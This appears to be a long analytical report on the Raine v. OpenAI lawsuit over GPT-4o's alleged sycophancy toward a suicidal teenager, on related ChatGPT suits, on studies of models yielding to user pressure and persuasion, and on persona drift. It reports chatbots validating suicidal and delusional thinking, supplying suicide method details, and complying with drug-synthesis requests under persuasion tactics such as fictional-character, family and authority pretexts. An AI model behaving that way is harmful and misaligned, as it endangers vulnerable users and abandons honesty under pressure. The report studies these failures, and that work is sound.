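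OpenAI was describing the April update when it admitted that GPT-4o "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but the parents' filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), quotes the admission as if it applied to the model in general. The postmortem still helps the Raines, because if OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in late April, it presumably had none when it released the version that Adam used.

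The Raines say Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually came to confide in it. By the following spring, they say, he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They allege that it validated his darkest thoughts, drew him away from his family, gave him detailed information about methods of suicide and offered to draft a note. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

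The Raines' main claim is that GPT-4o had a defective design. According to the complaint, California law treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Neither test requires an attacker or a maker who wanted the product to be dangerous. These tests apply well to a disposition, because a disposition is how the product behaves in ordinary use. The Raines do allege intent, saying that OpenAI gave GPT-4o "heightened sycophancy" and a human manner to make users dependent on it. They need to show intent mainly for their further claim that OpenAI acted with malice, on which they base a demand for punitive damages. The postmortem gives the malice claim little support, because it describes a company that carelessly failed to look for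 sycophancy.

The complaint lists several defects besides the features that encouraged dependence. One is a conflict in the Model Spec, which required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and, the Raines say, forbade it to ask users to clarify what they intended. Another is that OpenAI had no automatic way to end conversations about suicide, although ChatGPT refused and stopped when asked for the text of a copyrighted book. The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, and that no intervention followed. The system scored his last photograph, which showed his preparations, at 0% risk.

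The comparison with copyright is effective, but it proves less than the Raines suggest. Refusing to supply a song lyric does the user almost no harm, whereas ending a conversation with a suicidal person may leave them with nobody to talk to. That is a reason to keep the conversation going, but not to answer questions about suicide methods during it.

The complaint's strongest evidence about the model itself comes from OpenAI's own tests. The Raines cite the system card (a report on a model's testing) that OpenAI published in August 2025 for its next model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on safely handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole drop.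 But the perfect score on single prompts was clearly misleading for a product that people talk to for hours.

If each such conversation failed independently at a rate of 26.5%, a person who had four of them would have about a 71% chance of encountering at least one failure, even without trying to cause one.

### OpenAI's plea of misuse

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It argued that, if anything could be called a cause of Adam's death, the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine*, and at greater length by Futurism). According to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*, OpenAI said that its terms of service barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from using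 it for self-harm. It also said that the chatbot had given Adam information about suicide hotlines more than 100 times, and that he had found ways around its warnings, for instance by saying that he was "building a character".

The answer combines three separate arguments. The first, that Adam broke the terms of service, concerns what he had agreed to. The second, that his use was unforeseeable, contradicts the Raines' claim that he used ChatGPT in a foreseeable way, on which a design-defect claim may depend. The third, that he got around warnings, is a security argument. On this account, ChatGPT had a safeguard, a user defeated it with a pretext, and what happened next was the result of an attack.

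The claim that his use was unforeseeable is the hardest to accept. A company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has foreseen that some of them will. OpenAI also tested its models on questions about suicide, as it said in the postmortem. It could reply that it foresaw the questions but not that someone would persist through more than a hundred referrals to a hotline. That is a better argument, but the referrals also count against OpenAI because, if they came at the right moments, ChatGPT was repeatedly responding to the danger while the conversations continued.

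The argument about circumvention is stronger. People who want a model to produce forbidden material often say it is for a story, and Adam's pretext was a jailbreak by the usual definition. If ChatGPT would have refused him without it, he got past an existing safeguard.

But a safeguard that a user can get past with a single sentence about a fictional character is very weak. Manufacturers put childproof caps on medicine bottles because children try to open them, and a manufacturer whose cap came off at the first twist could hardly complain that the child had circumvented it. Teenagers are more resourceful than toddlers, and a determined person can get past almost any barrier, so OpenAI can't owe its users a perfect one. But if the Raines are right that the Model Spec told ChatGPT to assume good intentions and not to ask about them, ChatGPT was following OpenAI's instructions when it accepted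 the pretext.

The pretext also cannot explain everything in the complaint. In the final conversation, as the Raines quote it, Adam offered no story about a character. ChatGPT's reply referred to a date he had given for his suicide and included the words "I know what you're asking". When OpenAI filed its answer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that he also said OpenAI had twice changed the Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If he can prove that, OpenAI had asked for some of the behaviour it attributes to circumvention.

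OpenAI mainly objects that the quotations are selective. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said that the original complaint left out necessary context, including difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. This is a fair objection to any argument built on excerpts, but it bears mainly on what caused Adam's death. Other causes may have mattered a great deal, and ChatGPT's replies could still have been the product of a bad design.

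Not everyone at OpenAI blamed the user. The Decoder reported that one of OpenAI's developers had recently called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", which describes the model's disposition.

### When the user is also the person harmed

In an ordinary jailbreak, the adversary is someone other than the people who need protection. In *Raine*, OpenAI's defense treats Adam as the adversary, but the safeguards he allegedly attacked existed to protect him.

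This makes sense if a person's wishes conflict or change. Someone in a crisis may want information that they would be glad, a week later, not to have received. A safeguard then protects the later self from the earlier one. That purpose is reasonable, and the designer should expect users to resist it, but resistance does not make a user an enemy of the system. In Adam's case, the complaint contains evidence that he once asked for a safeguard. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to.

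Who a company treats as the adversary also affects what it would do next. If the problem is users who lie about their purpose, OpenAI should get better at detecting pretexts, check ages, enforce its terms, and measure how often a false story gets past the model. If the problem is the model's readiness to validate users and keep talking, those steps would not fix it for users who tell the truth. OpenAI would then have to change the training and measure how the model behaves over long conversations with people in distress. Its public safety work has included both kinds of measure, with protections for teenagers and work on how ChatGPT responds to distress, so in practice it has not relied on the theory in its legal answer.

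On the evidence so far, the Raines describe the failure better than OpenAI does, although they have not proved that it caused Adam's death or that OpenAI intended it. Safeguards that weaken in long conversations are a fault in ordinary use. Adam's pretext may also have circumvented the safeguards, which could reduce OpenAI's share of the blame but would not show that the model was sound.

Other lawsuits involve a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. One of the resulting suits alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Many security cases also involve harm to a third person, but if the allegation is right, ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's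 delusion without his having to trick it. Harm to a third person therefore does not prove that a failure was an attack.

A suit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is closer to ordinary misuse, since the user set out to harm others. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Ignorance would be a harder defence in *Raine*, where the parents say OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of messages.

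### The state of the litigation

On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco joined *Raine* with eleven other California cases in a single proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over, which stopped motions about evidence and challenges to the pleadings.

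Only two of the eight cases in the original petition concern minors, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes. OpenAI's point about parental consent will therefore not help it in the other six, where it will have to rely more on what the adult users did. The petitioners describe sycophancy as a design feature common to all eight cases. That makes the plaintiffs' case look more like a claim about a trait, because the same behaviour allegedly harmed very different people in very different conversations.

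On 14 October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits in San Francisco and expected them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed separate suits the same day. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states are now due to consider many of the same claims.

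The attorneys general cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. Arguing that a user misused the product is a weaker defense against that charge than against the Raines' claim, because the states can try to prove that the assurances were false without showing that any particular user used the product properly.

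## What makes a model give in to a user's pressure

The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases describe sycophancy as a feature of the product, while OpenAI's answer in *Raine* points to what the user did. Experiments can test these explanations more directly than a court can, because researchers can put the same question to several models and push back in several ways. If giving in is a trait, some models should do it much more than others, whatever the question. If it results from an attack, the user's tactic should make a large difference. Giving in may also depend mainly on the question, since a model that can work out why the user is wrong is presumably less likely to agree.

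### One script for eight models

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared all three influences in one experiment. It used 200 questions, 50 each on common facts, reasoning problems, open questions and mental health. Each question had a target, the answer that a simulated user would push for. If the question had a right answer, the target was a wrong one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. For an open question, the target was an opinion or choice for the model to endorse.

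The user had four turns in every conversation. In the first, the user asked only the question. In the other three, the user pushed the target in fixed, increasingly direct wording. One of the 13 pressure conditions used only these pushes, and the other 12 added a sentence before each one. In eight of those, the added sentence was a bad argument, such as a claim to twenty years of expertise or an assertion that everyone else agreed. In the other four, it expressed a feeling such as joy or despair.

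The researchers ran the script on eight models from eight developers, with reasoning (text in which a model works through a problem before it replies) switched off. They then ran two of the models again with maximum reasoning. Two other models graded the 103,939 replies. Human annotators checked a sample of 120 labels on which the two graders agreed, and confirmed 118.

The main result is the adoption rate, the share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorses the target, excluding those in which the model had endorsed it before the user pushed. For the eight models without reasoning, the overall rate was 13.2%, but it varied greatly by kind of question.

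| Kind of question | What the user pushes | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | A wrong answer that one lookup exposes | 1.3% |
| Shallow puzzles | A wrong answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| Deep puzzles | A wrong answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantities | An exact value that nobody has established | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | One side of a political dispute | 13.1% |
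| Personal choices | One of two reasonable options | 77.0% |

To compare the three influences, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic model, a formula that gives each conversation a probability of ending in adoption. Its inputs are the kind of question, the AI model and the class of tactic (plain, fallacious or emotional), and each input can change the effect of the others. They judged the formula by McFadden's R², which measures how much better it predicts the outcomes than the overall rate of 13.2% does:

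R² = 1 − ln L(formula) / ln L(overall rate)

Here L is the probability that each assigns to the full set of observed outcomes. An R² of 0 means the formula predicts no better than the overall rate, and 1 means perfect prediction. The full formula's R² was 0.523. The researchers then removed one input at a time, along with its interactions. R² fell by 0.485 without the kind of question, 0.139 without the AI model and 0.009 without the tactic. The drops add up to more than 0.523 because removing either of two inputs also removes the interaction between them.

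R² is hard to picture, so the last column below converts it into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version assigned to what happened.

| Version of the formula | R² | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rate only | 0 | 68% |
| Without the kind of question | 0.038 | 69% |
| Without the AI model | 0.384 | 79% |
| Without the tactic | 0.514 | 83% |
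| Full formula | 0.523 | 83% |

Someone who knows the model and how the user is pushing, but not what they are discussing, can predict whether the model will give in hardly any better than someone who knows only the overall rate.

### Questions the model can check

The best evidence for why the question matters comes from twelve logic puzzles that list clues about who lives in which house and owns which pet. Yang and colleagues asked two questions about each puzzle, using the same clues. For the shallow question, a single clue contradicts the answer the user pushes. For the deep question, ruling out that answer requires combining at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, a minimum that a solver program certified. All eight models gave in more often on the deep questions, by between 7 and 43 percentage points. The rate at which models adopted the user's answer reached 48.0% where refuting it took 12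 or 16 clues.

Deep questions might also be harder to answer, so this comparison doesn't show that checking is what matters. Solving one of the systems of linear equations with eight unknowns takes a long calculation, but anyone can refute a wrong solution by substituting it into the equations. Adoption on these systems was only about 6%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of them on its first reply, yet it ended up endorsing the user's wrong solution in 1.2% of conversations.

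That low figure counts only the final turn. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the wrong solution at some point in 27.6% of those conversations, but in nearly all of these it had withdrawn its endorsement by the end. On deep puzzles, it endorsed the wrong answer at some point in 59.8% of conversations, and at the end in 12.5%. Across the eight models, when a model withdrew on a question with a right answer, it returned to that answer only 23% of the time. A real user might well stop after the second reply and leave with the wrong answer. The three influences rank the same if one counts agreement at any turn, but some models look much better when only the final turn is counted.

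Yang and colleagues also separate two ways of giving in. They call it a flip when a model abandons an answer it can reliably work out, and deference when it follows the user on a problem it cannot solve. They counted a problem as one the model could solve if at least 80% of its first replies to the same question in the other twelve conditions were right, and as one it could not solve if at most 20% were. On deep puzzles, models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about problems they could solve and 35.5% of conversations about problems they could not. Even when models happened to give the right answer to a problem they usually failed, they gave it up 38.6% of the time.

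Most of the yielding on hard puzzles was therefore deference, which looks more like an unsure person following a confident one than like flattery. Deference is still partly a character trait, because a model can say when it cannot check a claim. On unknowable quantities, such as the exact number of stars in a particular dwarf galaxy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never ended up asserting the user's figure, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations.

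If models defer because they can't check the user's answer, a model that can solve the puzzle should stop deferring. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 solved all the deep puzzles on its first reply, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. Neither model then adopted a wrong answer in any conversation about a puzzle or a set of equations, whereas adoption on deep puzzles had been 19.2% for Claude and 12.5% for Luna. These results cover only two models and lack some of the hardest cases, because the researchers excluded Claude's replies that ran past the 64,000-token limit. Those replies came from 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations.

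### Questions with nothing to check

Personal choices had the highest adoption rate for every model, but it is doubtful how much of this was failure. One question was whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk. If the user keeps saying they would like the bath, a model that says "have the bath" has done nothing wrong. Other choices matter more, such as whether to mute a draining friend for a week or talk to them, but both options are still reasonable. The size of the question effect (0.485) partly reflects the experiment's mix of questions like these with factual ones, such as the capital of France.

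Which model is tested matters most in this part of the data. Endorsement of personal choices ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. On contested policy, where training usually teaches a model to stay neutral, endorsement ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. More reasoning had no consistent effect on endorsement of personal choices. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%.

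A trait should also show up in more than one setting. Gemini 3 Flash was the most compliant of the eight models on unknowable quantities and personal choices, but it endorsed a political position in only 2.3% of conversations. Yang and colleagues measured the agreement between the models' rankings on different tasks at 0.53, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is identical rankings. This suggests that some models are generally more compliant than others, although the order varies considerably by task.

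Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, found something similar with a different method. They measured how often 15 models gave in to one authoritative user and how often the models gave in to three other agents who agreed with one another. Models that yielded to the user tended to yield to the group too, but one rate accounted for only 31% of the variation in the other, and that estimate is uncertain with so few models.

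Their results also show that knowledge of the right answer does not always protect a model against pressure. Under strong group pressure, Qwen2.5-7B complied more than 60% of the time even when it had been almost certain of the right answer beforehand. It is a small, older model, so this result does not refute the finding that flips are rare in newer ones.

### Experiments in which the tactic matters

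In several other studies, the user's tactic matters much more. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, call the type of pressure "a dominant driver" of sycophancy in AI tutors. In their test, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. The student may use jargon from a more advanced theory that does not apply at this level, appeal to notes or a teacher, or plead not to be told they are wrong. The test combines each of 252 misconceptions from six subjects with all three kinds of pressure at three levels of confidence. The graders looked only at the tutor's reply to the pressure.

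| Student's pressure | GPT-5.2 gives in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea to save face | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three together | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two tutors have almost the same overall rate but quite different weak points. The grading is less reliable than it looks in the table. The same two models also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 rated none of its own replies sycophantic. The authors settled the 530 disagreements between the judges themselves and rated 520 of those replies sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10. If the same proportion holds for all such replies, the true overall rate is about 23%, and nobody knows how the missed cases divide among the three kinds of pressure.

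The user's tactics also mattered in Pokharel and Agrawal's *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which tested three models on multiple-choice questions in six languages. On one of the two question sets, GPT 5.4 mini gave up 48% of its correct answers when the user said they were wrong and told it to reconsider, but only 14% when the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure. Llama 3.1 8B was most susceptible to emotional appeals.

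These rates are far higher than the 3.5% for flips on deep puzzles, partly because Pokharel and Agrawal assumed a model knew an answer if it answered correctly once. Llama was right about half the time. If it was choosing among four options and guessed whenever it did not know, about a third of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The user in these experiments also never proposed another answer, so a model that changed its answer was following an instruction to reconsider rather than adopting someone else's view.

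Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for different kinds of sycophancy inside Gemma 2 9B. They put the model in 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to play one of three characters, who agreed out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy, and moral arguments the least. But the instructions had a larger effect than the kind of pressure. On a sycophancy index from 0 to 1, the three characters scored between 0.79 and 0.99 under every kind of pressure, while the model without a character scored about 0.35.

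The three characters' replies were hard to tell apart. An AI judge sorting them into five conditions, including a neutral one and an anti-sycophantic one, was right 57.8% of the time. The model's internal activations separated the characters perfectly, but this is weaker evidence for three kinds of sycophancy than it seems, because the characters had different instructions and the activations may only reflect that difference in text. In a version without characters, the separation was still 96.7%, but the situations differed in wording, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge could explain the result.

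In the largest of these experiments, described in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller models with reasoning switched on to help make regulated drugs. They tested seven principles of persuasion from Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, comparing each with a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not use the principle. They covered six substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised full or partial compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

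| Principle | How the prompt used it | Control | With persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | The model has already met a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert asks | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
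| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |

Each of the seven persuasion principles raised compliance in all three models. Even with the control prompts, which didn't use the principle under test, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. This suggests that the setting of a request can matter more than the persuasion added to it.

The effect was larger in some cases. For one steroid, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when a sister did, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*. The article slightly overstates the overall effect when it reports that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. Based on the published rates, the odds rose by a factor of 1.9.

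*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the group's preliminary study of the older GPT-4o mini, found a larger average effect, with compliance rising from about 33% to 72%. GPT-4o mini was not a reasoning model, and one of the requests was only to insult the user, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real progress.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The tactic has about as large an effect in Yang and colleagues' data as in the tutoring benchmark. Rates across their 13 conditions ranged from 9.1%, when the user said the model must either agree or not care, to 17.4%, when the user said everyone else agreed. That spread of 8 percentage points is close to the 9 and 10 points for the two tutors. But rates in Yang and colleagues' data also range from 1.3% to 77.0% depending on the question, so the tactic's modest effect can be negligible by comparison. In the tutoring benchmark, a similar effect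 can be dominant because the two tutors differ by only 0.2 points and rates for the six subjects range only from 10.4% to 17.5%.

McFadden's R² allows a rough comparison across the experiments. The figures below come from the published rates and include only the tactic's average effect, not its interactions.

| Experiment | Lowest and highest rate by tactic | R² for the tactic alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
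| 13 conditions, eight models | 9.1% and 17.4% | 0.008 |
| Tutoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9% and 17.9% | 0.015 |
| Tutoring, GPT-5.2 | 7.7% and 18.1% | 0.023 |
| Drug requests, control and persuasion | 35.3% and 51.3% | 0.019 |
| Multiple choice, GPT 5.4 mini | 14.1% and 47.6% | 0.09 |

Most of the conflict disappears on a common scale. GPT 5.4 mini is still an exception, which an average over several models would hide.

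The experiments also use different baselines. Every conversation in Yang and colleagues' experiment contained three pushes, so their figure of 0.009 measures only what an argument or a feeling adds to plain insistence. Plain repetition worked as well as most of the alternatives, with 15.0% adoption. Of all final adoptions, 84.0% first appeared right after the first push. Their formula also put eight bad arguments into one class, where the strong ones and the weak ones cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues compared persuasion with no persuasion, which leaves more room for an effect.

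How much a tactic changes the outcome also depends on the questions chosen. It can hardly make a difference if models almost never give in, as with facts, or nearly always do, as with the choice of a bath. Meincke and colleagues deliberately picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it exaggerates how much persuasion would matter for requests in general.

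Persuasive users can be a security risk even when persuasion has a low R². The 16-point rise in compliance with drug requests corresponds to an R² of only 0.019, because most outcomes remain hard to predict whether or not the user is persuasive. But an attacker can benefit from a higher chance of success without predicting outcomes. In the steroid case, the chance rose from 6% to 66%, which cuts the average number of attempts needed from about 17 to between one and two. Attackers can also choose the question and the model, so they benefit from all three influences at once.

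For ordinary users, then, Yang and colleagues are probably right that the question asked matters most. In most cases where the question has an answer, whether the model gives in depends on whether it can check that answer. The model's own disposition counts for more when there is nothing to check. Anthropic's finding that Claude was more sycophantic about relationships and spirituality than about other subjects fits this account. Tactics have the most effect on requests a model might either refuse or accept, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

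### What a single sycophancy score can show

Researchers disagree about what a sycophancy score should count. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they differed in how they rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, where 1 would mean that all the experts gave the same ratings. The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.960, mainly because averaging so many people's ratings cancels out their differences.

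Ye and colleagues sort the behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and whether they are explicit or implicit. On average, experts counted bending to the user's position as sycophantic whether the model did it openly or through selective framing. They were more selective about which behaviours towards the person counted, rating unwarranted praise 1.74 on average and language that merely conveys deference 0.21. A test of whether a model changes a factual answer would miss both, along with much of what went wrong in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

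Models can rank in the opposite order for sycophancy depending on which behaviour a benchmark tests. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models change factual answers when a user objects, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests whether models validate users who ask for advice.

The models' ranking can depend on the mix of questions, even when the definition and the experiment stay the same. The table applies Yang and colleagues' rates for two models to two imaginary tests.

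| Mix of questions | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% contested policy, 20% unknowable quantities | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| 20% contested policy, 80% unknowable quantities | 28.9% | 4.3% |

Either test would produce a respectable-looking score, but a buyer who saw only one would choose the wrong model for some purposes. A developer who keeps the questions, script and graders fixed can use a single score to check whether a new version gives in more than the old one. OpenAI lacked such a check in April 2025. The score cannot show why the model gives in, or how often it would do so if someone used the most effective tactic on the subject where the model is weakest.

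### Which remedy follows

If yielding is a trait, the natural remedy is to train the model on examples in which it keeps a correct answer under pressure. Ye and colleagues think this may work for open agreement with factual errors. Flattery and tactful omissions are harder to train away, because a model that never softens anything is unpleasant to talk to and may be harmful to someone in distress. Companies also differ on what they are correcting. In Ye and colleagues' reading, OpenAI's specification treats sycophancy mainly as a failure to give accurate information, while Anthropic's constitution treats it as a failure of character.

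To make a model less likely to give in, Yang and colleagues recommend turning on reasoning, dividing hard problems into steps that are easy to check, and asking a question without including the answer one prefers. These are good habits, but they depend on the user. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer won't think to leave it out, and an attacker will include it on purpose.

Some evidence suggests that helping a model think makes it resist pressure better than telling it to be firm. When Pokharel and Agrawal told Llama to put accuracy before agreement, it gave up correct answers more often on one set of questions (up 3.5 points) and less often on another (down 4.0 points). Asking it to reason step by step cut the rate by 22 and 28 points on the same sets. For GPT 5.4 mini, however, the instruction to be firm worked slightly better than step-by-step reasoning.

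The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Pokharel and Agrawal used one prompt for models that abandoned a right answer and another for models that never had one. This improved on the best single prompt by at most 0.39 percentage points. They tested only changes to the prompt, so the distinction may still matter for training.

Reasoning is a much weaker defence against someone who wants forbidden help. The three models in the drug experiments used reasoning and sometimes noted in it that the user was trying to flatter them, yet persuasion still worked. Thinking longer can help a model solve a puzzle, but it does not establish whether someone asking for a drug recipe is a chemistry student. For such requests, developers need security measures like monitoring conversations and testing a model with the tactics that work best against it.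 Kasneci and Kasneci want similar testing for AI tutors before schools use them, with a separate failure rate for each kind of pressure.

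## Persona drift and persona-based jailbreaks

The persuasion experiments varied how a user asked for something forbidden. In another common jailbreak, the user tells the model to play a hacker or an extremist and then asks for that character's advice. Models also drift out of their usual character in conversations where nobody is attacking them. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu and colleagues tracked both kinds of departure with one measure and reduced both with one intervention. If their results hold up, an attack and the model's own disposition may lead to the same failure.

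### Finding the axis

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. These numbers reflect the subject and style of the text. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether they also reflect the character the model is playing.

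They studied three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A second AI model judged whether each reply was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining replies. The jester average, for example, represents what the model's replies as a jester have in common across questions. They did the same for the default Assistant, using replies the model gave as itself.

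Several hundred such lists are too hard to interpret by reading them, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If someone records the height, arm length and leg length of a thousand adults, each adult is a point in three dimensions, and the points lie close to a line that runs from small people to large ones. That line is the first principal component, and a person's position along it captures most of the information in the three measurements. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first.

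For the roles, the first component ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and it was very similar in all three models. The default Assistant lay only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. The main difference among a model's characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles the model fully adopted. To find a reply's position on the axis, they multiply each number in its average activations by the corresponding number in the axis and add up the products. This total is called the projection, and a high one means the model is close to its default character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from 40 prompts that would suit either an assistant or a character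 such as a talking dog.

Much of this structure exists before post-training. The researchers ran the same replies through the base version of Gemma and found almost the same components. When they pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly and helpful.

### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona in coding conversations. All three moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever AI played the user. In writing conversations, Llama was very stable but Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because the simulated users asked for particular creative voices.

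The researchers also grouped individual user messages by the position of the reply that followed.

| Messages that keep the model near the Assistant | Messages that move it away |
| --- | --- |
| A request for a checklist or another bounded task | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| A technical question | A demand to describe what its experience is like |
| A request to edit or tighten a text | A request for prose in a specific authorial voice |
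| A practical how-to question | An emotional disclosure by a vulnerable user |

The user's latest message affects the model's persona more than the persona's previous position does, so drift isn't necessarily gradual. Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply from the meaning of the user's message alone, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A long conversation can still do damage, because the user's messages may become more intimate or more insistent as it goes on.

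Fifteen turns is also short for coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long sessions as coding agents and found substantial drift in some of them. The drift appeared mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, did not reliably reset it. Some of the 23 are commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot read, so the study measured drift in what the models write, which may not match a position on the axis. Still, it would be unwise to assume that coding keeps a model in character indefinitely.

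Researchers disagree about why drift happens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, and suggests that sycophancy may make this worse. But that evidence concerns assigned roles, and a model that stops following its role tends to return to its defaults. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the model had no system prompt, and it moved away from its default. Weaker instruction-following therefore doesn't explain this kind of drift well, although sycophancy could still contribute.

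*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) takes another explanation from the writer nostalgebraist, which is that developers never fully specified who the Assistant is, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. This fits the finding that questions about a model's inner life are very effective at moving it away from the Assistant persona, since inner life is the part of the character that developers have specified least.

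### How far drift predicts harm

A model that has left its default character may still be harmless. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocent questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The model's distance from the Assistant end after the opening had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 with the share of harmful replies, so it accounted for between 15% and 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. For models far from that end, the share of harmful replies depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more likely to help with a crime.

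Every opening in this experiment told the model to play a role, which is how a persona-based jailbreak begins. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about models that drift without such an instruction. The evidence on those models consists of a few case studies.

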